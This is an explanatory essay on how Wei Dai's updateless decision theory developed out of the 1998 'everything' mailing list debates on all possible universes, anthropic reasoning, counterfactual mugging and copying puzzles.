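# How updateless decision theory grew out of the "everything" mailing list's debates about all possible universes

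## The "everything" mailing list and the ideas it discussed

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, published in August 2009 on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning. Under UDT, an agent picks the response with the best results across all the possibilities it cares about, without first using its observations to narrow them down. Much of the thinking behind the theory goes back to arguments on the "everything" mailing list, which Dai founded in January 1998 to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist.

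UDT amends the standard account of choice, which has two steps. The first is updating, which means discarding the possibilities that conflict with an observation and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two urns you draw from. One holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. Before the draw, each ball in the small urn has a probability of 1/20, and each ball in the large urn has a probability of 1/2,000. You draw number 7. The only remaining possibilities are ball 7 from the small urn and ball 7 from the large one, and the first is a hundred times as probable as the second. After rescaling, the small urn has a probability of 100/101, or about 99%. Bayes' theorem is the general formula for this calculation.

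The second step is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a bet pays you $10 if your urn is the small one and costs you $100 if it is the large one, and that your utility is proportional to dollars. Before the draw, the bet loses $45 on average, so you should refuse it. After you draw the 7, it gains about $9 on average, so you should accept. UDT leads to the same choices here. The two approaches differ in odder cases, where there are copies of the agent or somebody can predict what the agent will do.

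### How the list began

On 11 January 1998, Wei Dai started a thread called "algorithmic complexity of God" on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology (*Timeline of Wei Dai publications*). Another member posted a link to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997). Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, remarked that the paper seemed to mirror points that "Wei and Nick" had raised (Nick is presumably the philosopher Nick Bostrom). Dai replied on 15 January and compared it with physicist Max Tegmark's *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (Dai, 1998, *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*). The two papers had similar and complementary ideas, and neither cited the other. Dai guessed that the idea of all possible universes was old and that only the recognition of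 its "non-trivial implications" was recent. He also doubted that Extropians was the right place to pursue it.

Less than four hours later, Dai (1998) sent out *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, which invited people to a new list and posed five questions. What is the set of all possible universes? What is a reasonable probability distribution, before and after observation, for the universe I am in? Why do we believe that the past and future are both non-random, but that the future is more random than the past? Before observing anything, should we expect a universe to have many observers, perhaps infinitely many? How can we, or should we, predict the future and "postdict" the past? All five are about what to believe, but choice soon came up too. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai opened a thread on "probability and decision theory" that March.

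Dai named the Schmidhuber and Tegmark papers as a basis for discussion, along with Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996). Bostrom, Finney and Schmidhuber all became regulars. Schmidhuber acknowledged the list's posters in his long technical paper *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and said that some of its text came from his replies to them. Russell Standish, a mathematician at the University of New South Wales, wrote about why observers should find themselves in simple universes. Bruno Marchal, a logician who had set out his views in a 750-page report in French, held that much of physics must follow from theoretical computer science, through what machines can correctly say about themselves. In January 1999 Dai asked the list whether consciousness depends on information or on computation, and Jacques Mallah was among those who argued over the question.

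### Two versions of "everything"

The all-universes hypothesis is the claim that every possible universe exists, and its content depends on what "possible" means. For Tegmark it means mathematically consistent. He supposes that some mathematical structure describes our world exactly, and asks why it should exist physically when other, equally consistent structures do not. His example is a pair of structures in which the proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron in one and 1,996 times in the other. He answers that every structure that exists mathematically, meaning every structure free of contradiction, also exists physically. Some structures contain what Tegmark calls self-aware substructures, parts complex enough for logical thought, and these take their surroundings for a real physical world, as we do.

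Schmidhuber takes "possible" to mean computable. He imagines a Great Programmer whose computer runs every program. A single short program can do this by running the first program on every second step, the second program on every second remaining step, and so on. It eventually runs every step of every program, even though some programs never halt. A universe is the history that one of these programs prints out, a sequence of states that each take finitely many bits to describe.

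Tegmark and Schmidhuber both answered the obvious complaint, that it is extravagant to suppose all universes exist, by arguing that a complete set can be simpler than one of its members. Tegmark gave the example of the whole numbers. A trivial program lists them all, while singling out a typical large number *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits. Schmidhuber argued similarly that the program that runs all universes is very short, whereas almost every individual universe is too irregular for any description much shorter than itself. This answers the complaint if a theory's extravagance is measured by the length of its description, but it won't persuade a reader who measures it by the number of things we would have to believe in.

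*Existence vs non-existence*, a post to the Extropians list, treated the two ensembles as much the same, since computer programs can be more or less matched with mathematical objects. Schmidhuber thought that each ensemble contains the other in a certain sense, because a program can list everything provable from any set of axioms, and number theory can encode every computation. The two may still differ over universes that no finite description picks out. Schmidhuber excludes these, and he could not tell whether Tegmark wanted to include them.

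### Why the universes need weights

If every universe exists, you learn nothing from being told that a particular one exists. James Higgo, another list member, could not see why generating the universe would take more than a two-line program that counts upward forever. Marchal (1999), in *RE: delayed reply*, agreed that this was true and even trivial to prove on his own assumptions. But he doubted that Higgo could derive anything from it without the theory of universal computers, a measure on computational histories, or both. A measure is a weight assigned to universes or observers when a plain count is infinite or gives no answer.

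For example, three programs with the binary codes 0, 10 and 110 might each produce a universe containing an observer who has seen the sun rise every morning so far. The sun rises again tomorrow in the first universe but not in the other two. If the three universes count equally, the observer should give tomorrow's sunrise a probability of 1/3. If each program is instead weighted by 2 to the minus its length, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which rescale to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so sunrise becomes more likely than not.

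Both methods give an answer for three programs. But suppose the list continues forever with 1110, 11110 and so on, and the sun fails in all the added universes. As programs are added, the first program's equal share falls to 1/4, then 1/5, and keeps shrinking towards zero. Equal shares are impossible for the infinite list, because the total is infinite if each program gets the same positive probability and zero if each gets zero. The length weights still add up to one, and the first program gets 1/2.

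In *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, Dai (1999) pointed out to Bostrom that a universe may contain infinitely many observers, in which case I cannot be equally likely to be any one of them. Schmidhuber used the same argument against Tegmark, who had given all mathematical structures equal statistical weight. Tegmark did see that "some form of measure" was necessary, because his theory predicts that our world is the most generic one consistent with our observations, and "generic" has no meaning without weights. He admits he once thought the theory was refuted by the fact that space has three dimensions. There are infinitely many higher numbers of dimensions, and if observers could live in all of them, the chance of finding ourselves in a space with so few would be almost zero. A result in physics saved the theory by showing that there are no stable atoms in more than three dimensions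 of space.

The standard way to weight by length is the universal distribution, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin. An object's weight is the sum of 2^(−length) over all the programs that produce it. This is the probability of generating one of those programs by tossing a coin for each bit. No program may be the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than one; the codes above meet this condition. Schmidhuber used an alphabet of three symbols, 0, 1 and a comma, so in his version each additional symbol in a program divides its weight by three.

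Some of Dai's questions now have at least a rough answer. Schmidhuber reasoned that because our universe's history is far less noisy than it could have been, a short program probably generates it, so the future should stay partly predictable. Standish (2000), in *Why Occam's Razor*, concluded more generally that we should find ourselves in one of the simplest universes compatible with our existence. The weakness in this reasoning is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the weights by no more than a constant factor, however long the history, but that factor can be arbitrarily large. With only three programs to compare, a different language could easily give the reliable sunrise the longest code.

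### Which observer am I?

Weighting universes isn't enough to predict what an observer will see, since one universe may contain many observers. According to Tegmark, what someone perceives is determined by which structure they are in, which self-aware substructure of it they are, and which instant it is. The last two specify an observer-moment, which is one observer's state of mind at one time. By June 1998, in *possibilities for I and Q* (1998), Dai was already considering whether to apply the universal distribution directly to "observer-instants".

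People who reason about their own place among observers usually start from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some set, called your reference class. Some add the self-indication assumption (SIA), which treats your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Bostrom named SIA, though in 1996 he called it an axiom rather than an assumption.

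The doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie defended at book length, replaces the balls in the urns with people. Either 10 people will ever have lived or 1,000 will. You start out undecided between the two, then learn that you were the seventh to be born.

| | 10 people ever | 1,000 people ever |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
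| Chance of being the seventh, by SSA | 1/10 | 1/1,000 |
| Result with SSA alone | 100/101 | 1/101 |
| Probability after SIA, before you learn your rank | 1/101 | 100/101 |
| Result with SIA and SSA together | 1/2 | 1/2 |

On SSA alone, you should be 99% sure that humanity ends early. Many people object that nobody drew them from an urn. Bostrom replies by imagining a person in an isolation chamber who does not know her birth rank. Learning that it was above 10 would prove that 1,000 people will have lived. Learning that it is 10 or below must therefore count as evidence for the smaller total, because if one result would raise her confidence in the larger total, the other must lower it. The argument still applies to us, even though we have always known our rank, if we never fully took it into account.

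SIA exactly cancels the shift, a result Bostrom credits to Dennis Dieks. A world with 1,000 people offers a hundred times as many chances to exist as a world with 10, but the chance of being seventh in it is a hundred times smaller. Bostrom called SIA "admittedly dubious" on its face but thought it might be the only consistent way to resist the argument. Leslie rejected it. He held that merely possible people never find themselves anywhere, so being alive could not in itself be evidence for the larger population.

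Bostrom also used a bet to test doomsday reasoning. In this case, three buildings hold 100 sleepers each, one to a floor, and a fourth holds three sleepers, on its lowest three floors. An experimenter picks a building at random and wakes everyone in it. You wake and find yourself on the second floor. Reasoning in the doomsday manner, you start with a 75% probability that the building is full, treat yourself as a random occupant of whichever building was picked, and end at 8%. But three of the four people on second floors are in full buildings, which makes the probability 75%. The experimenter offers you $100 if your building is the nearly empty one, against a loss of $1,000 if it is full. At 8% the bet looks worth about $9 to you. At 75% you lose $725 on average, and if everyone on the lowest three floors takes the bet, the experimenter makes $8,700 in four typical runs. (Bostrom's text swaps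 the two outcomes, but his total of $8,700 fits only this version.) According to Bostrom, Leslie replied that this holds when the experiment is repeated many times, but that in a single run expected utility is no longer the guide to probability. So by 1996 the dispute over what to believe had already become partly a dispute over how belief and betting are connected.

The doomsday result also depends on who belongs in the reference class. Suppose that on the larger hypothesis the last 990 "people" are computers, the "mind children" that the roboticist Hans Moravec expected to succeed us. If they count as observers, SSA gives 99% for the early end. If they don't, both hypotheses have 10 members, so your rank gives no evidence for either and the probability stays at 50%. Bostrom could exclude oak trees, because nobody could have turned out to be an oak. He could also rule out defining the class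 by reference to yourself, say as everyone born on or after the day you were born, because anybody would come early in such a class. Neither rule settles whether the computers count. Dai's *no need for anthropic reasoning* (February 2001) called the choice of reference class "a serious problem" for this whole style of argument, and suggested that one might be able to use a theory of everything without such arguments.

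## The decision rule of August 2009 and what its author drew on

Dai published the first statement of UDT on 13 August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Its decision rule never requires an agent to determine which observer it is. Eight years earlier, Dai had suggested doing without arguments about one's place among observers. In February 2010 he revised the rule so that the agent picks a whole policy at once, and the first version is now called UDT1.

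### The rule, step by step

Dai asks you to imagine that you are the decision algorithm of an AI. You have your own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, that records all of the AI's memories and sensory data. You must return another string, Y, which is the decision. "Run S" doesn't answer the problem, because the question is what S should be.

To choose between two outputs, Y and Z, you need to know what follows from each. Dai starts with programs as mathematical objects, leaving aside whether any machine runs them. If a program P runs S on the input X at some step, choosing Y means that P receives Y there instead of Z, and you can trace the difference through the rest of the program. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of the choice. The wider class of logical consequences also covers programs that never run S but run another subroutine, S′, that always gives the same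 answer. Since S′ can't return Z when S returns Y, your choice determines what happens in those programs too. The connection can also be partial, as when S′ agrees with S on only some inputs, or returns only the first bit of S's output.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, shows how this works. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take only the closed box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes when you choose. Causal decision theory counts only what an act physically causes, so it recommends taking both, which gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed box holds. Suppose the predictor works by simulating you. In a comment under his post, Dai explained that S would find two places where the world program runs it, once inside the simulation and once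 for real. S returns the same answer in both places, so you get $1,000 if it returns "both" and $1 million if it returns "closed box only".

Dai extends the account from programs to the physical world by treating the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine or, if no program can generate the universe, as a mathematical object with S embedded in it. Your preferences about the world then become preferences about how that program runs. If you don't know which program our universe is, you need preferences about all the candidates. Dai therefore gives S, in advance, a list of the programs it cares about, ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩, and a utility function U on lists of the form ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is a complete history of how P1 runs, E2 is a history of P2, and so on.

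When S receives X, it looks inside the programs. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution, P_Y, over the lists of histories that might result. Dai calls the part of the algorithm that does this its "mathematical intuition". S then works out

expected utility of Y = Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩),

where the sum runs over all the possible lists, and returns the Y with the highest result. One reader objected that Y doesn't seem to appear in the sum. It comes in through the subscript, because each candidate output has its own distribution over histories.

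The probabilities in P_Y represent the agent's uncertainty about how a given set of programs would run if S returned Y, whereas in the standard account probabilities represent its uncertainty about which world it is in. If the programs involve no chance, an agent with unlimited powers of deduction would have no uncertainty of the first kind. The question of which universe is ours is handled by U. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, U can be split into a weight for each program and a utility for that program's history. Dai describes the weights as a probability distribution, but they are part of the agent's preferences. The theory is updateless in the sense that nothing the agent observes will change these weights.

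Dai left two large parts of the design unspecified. Nobody knew how the mathematical intuition should handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what you already know but that you haven't worked out. Nobody knew how to translate human wishes about the physical world into preferences about programs, either. Even the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty was "a temporary placeholder". Dai later raised another difficulty in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). The rule assumes that the agent can read its own code and inputs as strings of symbols, so that the links between its decisions and other agents' decisions become well-defined mathematical problems. People can't read themselves this way, so it isn't clear how they should reason about such links.

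### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first example came from *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, had posted that March. Omega, a stock character in these puzzles, is perfectly honest and can predict what people will do. It tells you that it tossed a fair coin and, because of how the coin landed, is asking you for $100. You gain nothing by paying now, but if the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given you $10,000 only if it predicted that you would pay in this case.

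In Nesov's version, tails leads to the request and heads to the payment. Dai's program reverses these, and I follow Dai's order here.

 The AI starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If it lands tails, the program never asks S for anything. It runs Omega's prediction function, which works out what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100". With utility equal to dollars and a perfect predictor, the final balances are:

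| What S returns on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that updates on seeing heads ignores the tails column, so it compares losing $0 with losing $100 and refuses to pay. An agent using UDT1 still gives each column its original weight of one half, so it pays.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Let p be the probability that Omega predicts giving if S gives, and q the probability that it predicts giving if S refuses. Giving is worth 50 + 5,000p dollars on average and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000q, so S should give whenever p exceeds q by more than 0.01. A predictor that is right 51% of the time, whether S gives or refuses, is accurate enough, since giving then averages $2,600 and refusing $2,550.

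The main argument for paying is that an agent that expects such offers and can rewrite its own code before the coin lands would rewrite itself to pay. An agent that refuses is therefore not reflectively consistent, meaning it would want to change how it makes decisions. This argument impressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who started LessWrong. He commented under Dai's post that unless someone found an even simpler algorithm with the same behaviour, "we may have to accept it".

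But the argument only shows what you would want before the toss. Someone who has seen the coin land heads, and who never promised anything, can reply that the plan was good but turned out badly, so they have no reason to pay for it now. UDT1 rules out this reply by giving the agent preferences that always weigh both outcomes. That makes the agent consistent, but it won't persuade someone whose preferences change when they see the coin.

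### Learning without updating

An agent that never updates can still learn from experience, because its output can depend on X. When S receives X, some programs may neither run S on X nor depend in any other way on what S returns. These programs add the same amount to the total for every option, so S can ignore them. The standard account gets the same result by setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

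In the earlier bet on the two urns, you have drawn number 7 and can accept or decline. At the original probabilities, accepting has a 1/20 chance of winning $10 and a 1/2,000 chance of losing $100, which adds 10/20 − 100/2,000, or 45 cents, to the total. Declining adds nothing. The other 1,008 balls don't matter, because your response to a 7 doesn't affect what you do when you draw one of them. An agent that updates would divide the 45 cents by the probability of drawing a 7, which is 101/2,000, and get $8.91. Dividing every option's value by the same positive number can't change which option is best, so the two methods agree.

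They give different answers in counterfactual mugging because what happens when the coin lands tails depends on what S returns on "heads", even though S never receives that input in that case. Updating is a shortcut that works when your response to an observation has no effect in the cases where you don't make that observation.

Dai made the same point with an urn of five red and five white balls, adapting an example of Yudkowsky's. Before each ball is drawn, an AI has to state the probability that it will be red. Its score for each ball is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour, so a correct prediction made with certainty scores zero and any other prediction scores below zero. The program takes a number from 1 to 10! (3,628,800) that fixes the order of the balls, and the AI tries to maximize its average score over all these orders.

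Suppose the first ball is red, as it is in half of the orders, or 1,814,400. The second ball is red in 806,400 of these and white in the other 1,008,000. S must return one number for the history "red", and that number affects its score in these 1,814,400 runs and no others. S's average score is highest when the number equals the proportion of these runs in which the second ball is red, 4/9. Bayes' theorem gives the same number, but S found it without changing the weight of any order.

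In Dai's sample run, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then three whites. The AI's predicted probabilities of red are 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, then zero for the last three balls. Its total score is about −7.98, the base-2 logarithm of 1/252. The method gets this score on each of the 252 equally likely colour sequences. An AI that always answered 1/2 would score −10.

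Dai also mentioned a cruder method of generating random functions from histories to predictions, calculating each one's average score and looking for a good one. This method searches over whole policies, whereas the main rule chooses an output only for the input it has received.

The rule gives a less familiar result when the number of observers varies. In an example of Yudkowsky's, if a coin lands tails, you wake up in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and a googolplex of copies (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) wake up in green rooms. Suppose you wake up in a red room. On SSA alone, with all the copies in your reference class, you should be almost certain of tails, because being the one copy in a red room is so unlikely after heads. Under UDT1, S runs once on the input "red room" after heads and once after tails, and both outcomes still have a weight of one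 half. The agent therefore bets as if the probability of tails were 50%, which is also what SIA and SSA give together.

Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". He thought one must either accept SIA or stop reasoning about one's place among observers at all, and he wasn't sure how to describe the algorithm's behaviour in terms of belief.

### All of mathematics as the default

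Dai's third example was the Level IV multiverse, Tegmark's later name for his version of the all-universes hypothesis. An AI for this setting would need preferences about all mathematical structures. Dai suggested that a utility function over combinations of sentences in set theory might represent these preferences. The AI would then "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason or form intuitions about.

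Dai proposed making this the default setting for a general decision theory, for two reasons. We can't rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically. We also can't rule out that we care about mathematical structures directly, in which case it doesn't matter whether they exist physically. Neither reason requires anyone to believe the all-universes hypothesis. The proposal is hard to carry out, though, because it needs a way to handle uncertainty in every area of mathematics and a way to turn vague human wishes into precise preferences about mathematical objects.

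One reader asked why Dai insisted on a harder version of the problem when nobody had yet solved it for simple, finite worlds. Dai replied that he wanted people to see how much work was left, and that the subject had interested him for a long time and he "couldn't resist bringing it up". The other two examples need only one short program each, so the reader was right that one can test the rule without the multiverse.

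### What Dai took from LessWrong

Dai began the post by saying that he was combining ideas from the forum with "a few of my own", since Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his timeless decision theory soon. He didn't say in the post which ideas were his, but his comments under it suggest that two parts of the theory, the idea that a choice has logical consequences and the idea of not updating, had different origins.

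Yudkowsky had also arrived at logical consequences. He congratulated Dai on what he called the key insight behind his own theory, and on 19 August he summarised that theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Suppose calculators on Mars and Venus are both working out 123 × 456. If you learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you know that the one on Venus does too. But on a standard causal diagram, one display shouldn't tell you anything about the other, because you already know exactly how both calculators started. Yudkowsky adds a point to the diagram for the result of the abstract calculation, and both displays depend on it. He treats decisions in the same way, so an agent should choose as though it controls the output of the computation it carries out, wherever else that computation occurs. *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) gives a much longer account.

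Dai probably didn't take this idea from Yudkowsky, who had withheld it for a possible PhD thesis and as a test for would-be AI researchers. Dai complained that people had wasted a lot of time trying to guess what the theory was. He had also spent days polishing his post because he expected to have to defend it fiercely, which makes sense only if he didn't know that Yudkowsky already agreed. Dai gave his own source in the same exchange: "For me it fell out of Tegmark's multiverse." If all mathematical structures exist, he asked, what could consequences be except logical consequences?

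Dai also credited Nesov with the idea of not updating. Yudkowsky's theory did update on what the agent saw, and Yudkowsky said he still didn't know how to make an agent using it pay in counterfactual mugging. Dai wrote that the solution "really belongs to Nesov", and that his own contribution was to understand it and restate it more clearly. He thought he had got the idea from a comment by Nesov in a discussion of *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling's book about bargaining and commitment. Nesov replied that he had been talking about the approach for months and had designed counterfactual mugging to show where it applies. He didn't consider it very new. He saw it as ordinary expected utility maximisation, applied to an agent's whole strategy or source code instead of its separate decisions.

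Others had come close to the same idea. One commenter had noticed the rule with a colleague about four months before Nesov posted it, but they hadn't written it up properly, partly because the rule didn't explain how to reason about algorithms that refer to each other's output. Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* came out in May 2006, described a similar case from the book in the discussion. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can deduce that the large box is empty, and Drescher argues that it should still give up the $1,000. Like Nesov, he would keep using the original probabilities of the coin toss, even in everyday situations. He added that the sacrifice is easier to justify if the coin is a quantum one and both outcomes really happen. Dai evidently knew Drescher's book, because he had looked for counterfactual mugging in it and couldn't find it. There is no sign that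 he took the idea from the book.

Philosophers were working on related questions. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, David Gauthier had argued in 1994 for choosing whole policies, and Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the idea to infinite decision problems in 2004. The three defended standard decision theory in cases where it leads to disaster only because agents can't bind themselves to a plan. Meacham (2009) argued against that defence in a draft of *Binding and Its Consequences* dated less than three months before Dai's post. Dai mentions none of this work in his post, and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

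### The problem of cooperation

The LessWrong discussions also gave Dai a problem that his rule didn't solve. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An exact copy of you will do whatever you do, so you should cooperate with it. It is much harder to say what to do against somebody who only resembles you.

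Dai imagined that Omega asks two people to design AIs, which will play one round against each other without seeing each other's code. He thought the designers' decisions were independent and that each would therefore want an AI that defects. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who argues that practically everyone will defect is already predicting the results of other people's reasoning, and assuming that it is a lot like their own.

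Dai then gave a sharper example in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Two AIs already use timeless decision theory, and you submit a third to play against one of them. The first two don't know whether they are facing each other or your AI. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, and mutual defection gives each player 1. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

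Suppose you submit an AI that uses causal decision theory and always defects. Each of the other two, which are timeless AIs, has a 50% chance of facing its twin. If it cooperates, it expects half of 5 plus half of 0, or 2.5. If it defects, its twin does too, so it gets 1 whichever opponent it faces. So it cooperates, and your AI gets 6. If you had submitted a third timeless AI, all three would have cooperated and yours would have got only 5. For the same reason, an agent that has to play the game itself would want to stop using timeless decision theory beforehand, if it could.

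Yudkowsky answered that his theory's guarantees didn't cover games where the others respond to how you decide as well as to what you decide. He also wondered whether the timeless AIs might refuse to cooperate if you submitted a defector, to discourage you from submitting one. That raises the question of who gets to commit first, which he listed as an open problem. In 2023 Dai still counted the example among the unsolved problems for UDT too. One commenter responded that the problem wasn't serious, because it always helps you if others wrongly believe that your choices will match theirs. This explains why the defector wins, but it gives the defector no reason to adopt UDT.

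### What Dai brought from earlier

In the 2009 comments, Dai said he had posted a similar idea to the "everything" list in 2001. Rereading the old post, he thought he "already had the essential idea" but hadn't pursued it very far. He explained that he had been less interested in AI at the time and had expected that an AI would be able to come up with such ideas by itself.

He also remembered thinking in 2001 that this was a "really alien way of reasoning" which probably nobody could practise. He made a very similar remark in a later list post, *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (Dai 2007), which discussed weighting observer-moments by the universal distribution and reasoning as if your own were a random draw from them. He considered this approach flawed but useful as a stepping stone to a more general rationality, which "looks very alien to us" and which he wasn't sure any of us could really practise.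 He may have had the same thought twice, or he may have misremembered the 2007 remark as dating from 2001. Either way, he was describing the goal in these terms two years before the LessWrong post.

In the 2007 post, Dai also worried that people would build the universal distribution into an AI, which would then be unable to believe in anything non-computable, whatever evidence it saw. This worry influenced the wording of the 2009 theory, UDT1, which allows for universes that no program can generate.

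Another list post, "proper behavior for a mathematical substructure", is dated 29 March 2006. Dai later called it a "proto-UDT", according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. The post came out about five weeks before Drescher's book and nearly three years before LessWrong began, so neither can have been its source.

In June 2012 Dai collected the questions behind the theory in *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*. They include Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, as well as several questions directly from the "everything" mailing list: how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist, how to avoid assuming that our universe is computable, and how to handle uncertainty about which observer you are. Dai explained in a comment that he had previously found it unclear how a decision could affect the wavefunction, the mathematical object that describes every branch of a quantum universe.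 He had considered, for example, the idea that a decision can't change the wavefunction and only selects the branch in which your consciousness continues.

In a comment on his 2023 post, Dai named anthropic reasoning, meaning reasoning about one's place among observers, as his original reason for thinking in the "updateless" direction. This is compatible with the credit he gave Nesov in 2009, since anthropic problems could have started his search for a way to avoid updating, and Nesov's answer to a different problem could have given him the general solution. The 2009 comments are the better evidence for Nesov's contribution, because Dai wrote them while the discussion was still going on. The mailing list posts are evidence for the anthropic starting point, and they don't depend on anyone's memory.

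The first link in the 2012 list leads to its earliest item, a 1997 post that predates the "everything" list. Dai said he had no interest in AI at the time. He was wondering how people would deal with probabilities once it became possible to copy minds.

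## Probability for people who can be copied

In the 1997 post, an experimenter gives a volunteer a sleeping pill and then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the experimenter makes an exact duplicate of the sleeper, puts the two in separate, identical rooms and wakes them both. If it lands tails, the sleeper wakes up alone in one of the rooms. Nobody who wakes up can tell whether they are the original or a clone. Everyone has to give the probability that they are a clone and the probability that the coin landed heads. The original then learns that they are not a clone and has to give the probability of heads again.

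Dai had just joined the Extropians list and asked people to say if the question was out of place there. He could see two sets of answers:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| You are a clone | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The coin landed heads | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The coin landed heads, given that you are the original | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Set A gives heads a probability of 1/2 and splits it equally between the two people who would then wake up, so "tails, original" gets 1/2 and "heads, original" and "heads, clone" get 1/4 each. Set B gives each of these three possibilities 1/3. The answer to the third question comes from removing the clone and rescaling the other two probabilities, which gives "heads, original" 1/3 in set A and 1/2 in set B. SSA leads to set A if the sleepers are the only members of the reference class, and adding SIA leads to set B.

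### Frequencies and evidence

Yudkowsky chose set A. In his reply to Dai, he argued that waking up is no evidence of how the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. The other two answers follow from that.

In his reply to Dai, Finney tried to settle the question by repeating the experiment. Everyone who comes out of one run goes into the next, and each probability is the fraction of the time these people have seen the event happen. He worked through six tosses that alternate between heads and tails, which turn one person into eight. On average, these eight were new clones after 1/4 of the tosses and saw heads on 1/2 of them. Leaving out the tosses that had just created them, they saw heads on an average of 49/160 of the remaining tosses, or about 31%. This figure approaches 1/3 as the sequence gets longer, so the results agree with set A.

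But Finney had picked a sequence with equal numbers of heads and tails, and he soon saw that this was a mistake. Six heads in a row come up only once in 64 tries, but they leave 64 people who all remember six heads. The 64 possible sequences together produce 729 people, because each person becomes two after heads and stays one after tails. On average, these people saw heads on 2/3 of their tosses and were new clones after 1/3 of them, as in set B.

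Dai preferred set B but rejected this argument for it. In his answer to Finney, he imagined the experimenter killing every clone at the end of each run. This shouldn't change what anyone believes on waking up, but the only survivor would remember seeing heads half the time and never having been a clone. Counting every awakening instead of the survivors' memories would avoid this problem, since clones account for a third of all awakenings. But if you pick a run at random and then one of the people in it, you get a clone only a quarter of the time. You therefore can't use frequencies to choose between the two sets without first deciding what to count, which was the point in dispute.

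Dai's own argument starts from the third question. Suppose you wake from an ordinary sleep and learn that you are not a clone, and that a coin was tossed overnight and somebody boiled a glass of water if it landed heads. You should give heads a probability of 1/2. The same goes if somebody instead scanned your brain on heads and stored the result in a computer. Dai thought the probability should still be 1/2 if somebody duplicated you on heads, because once you know you are the original, the clone is just rearranged matter that you can't observe.

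If the probability of heads, given that you are not a clone, is 1/2, then "heads, original" and "tails, original" are equally likely. After heads, you are equally likely to be the original or the clone, so "heads, original" and "heads, clone" are also equally likely. All three possibilities therefore have a probability of 1/3.

Dai admitted that this looks strange from outside. The volunteer says "1/2" before going to sleep and "2/3" on waking up, though nothing surprising has happened. But set A has a similar problem. If the copying were slightly defective, so that the original could always tell that they were the original, they would say "1/2" at night and "1/3" in the morning.

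Yudkowsky told Dai that the changes balance out, because the original lowers the probability of heads to 1/3 while a clone, if there is one, raises it to 1. He compared this to a game in which somebody tosses coin A and, if it lands heads, tosses coin B. You get $20 if both land heads. If you don't get $20, the probability that coin A landed tails is 2/3. Likewise, learning that you are not a clone is evidence for tails, because heads could have made you one.

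The analogy works only if something in Dai's experiment corresponds to coin B. With the two coins, there is one person, and chance determines whether that person gets the money. In Dai's experiment, both people are certain to wake up after heads, and no further event determines which of them is "you". The analogy will seem natural only to someone who thinks of waking up as a kind of lottery in which you land in one of the available bodies.

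Dai conceded that his justifications were "not terribly convincing" and then gave two more. In one, he supposed that a perfect clone makes the original's answer 1/3 and a boiled glass of water makes it 1/2, and considered cases in between, such as a clone that is 1% or 10% defective, or one that dies immediately after waking up. He thought the only consistent answer was 1/2 throughout. But a supporter of set A could count the clone as a fraction *w* of somebody you might have been. The original's probability of heads would then be 1/(2 + *w*), which rises smoothly from 1/3 to 1/2 as *w* falls from one to zero.

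### Bets and outsiders

Dai's other reason was that an experimenter could profit from originals who give heads a probability of 1/3. Such an original should accept a bet that costs $3 on heads and pays $1.50 on tails, since the expected gain at that probability is zero. But the coin is fair and every run contains exactly one original, so the experimenter collects $3 half the time and pays $1.50 the other half, making 75 cents per run on average. At a probability of 1/2, the fair bet has equal stakes and the experimenter makes nothing on average.

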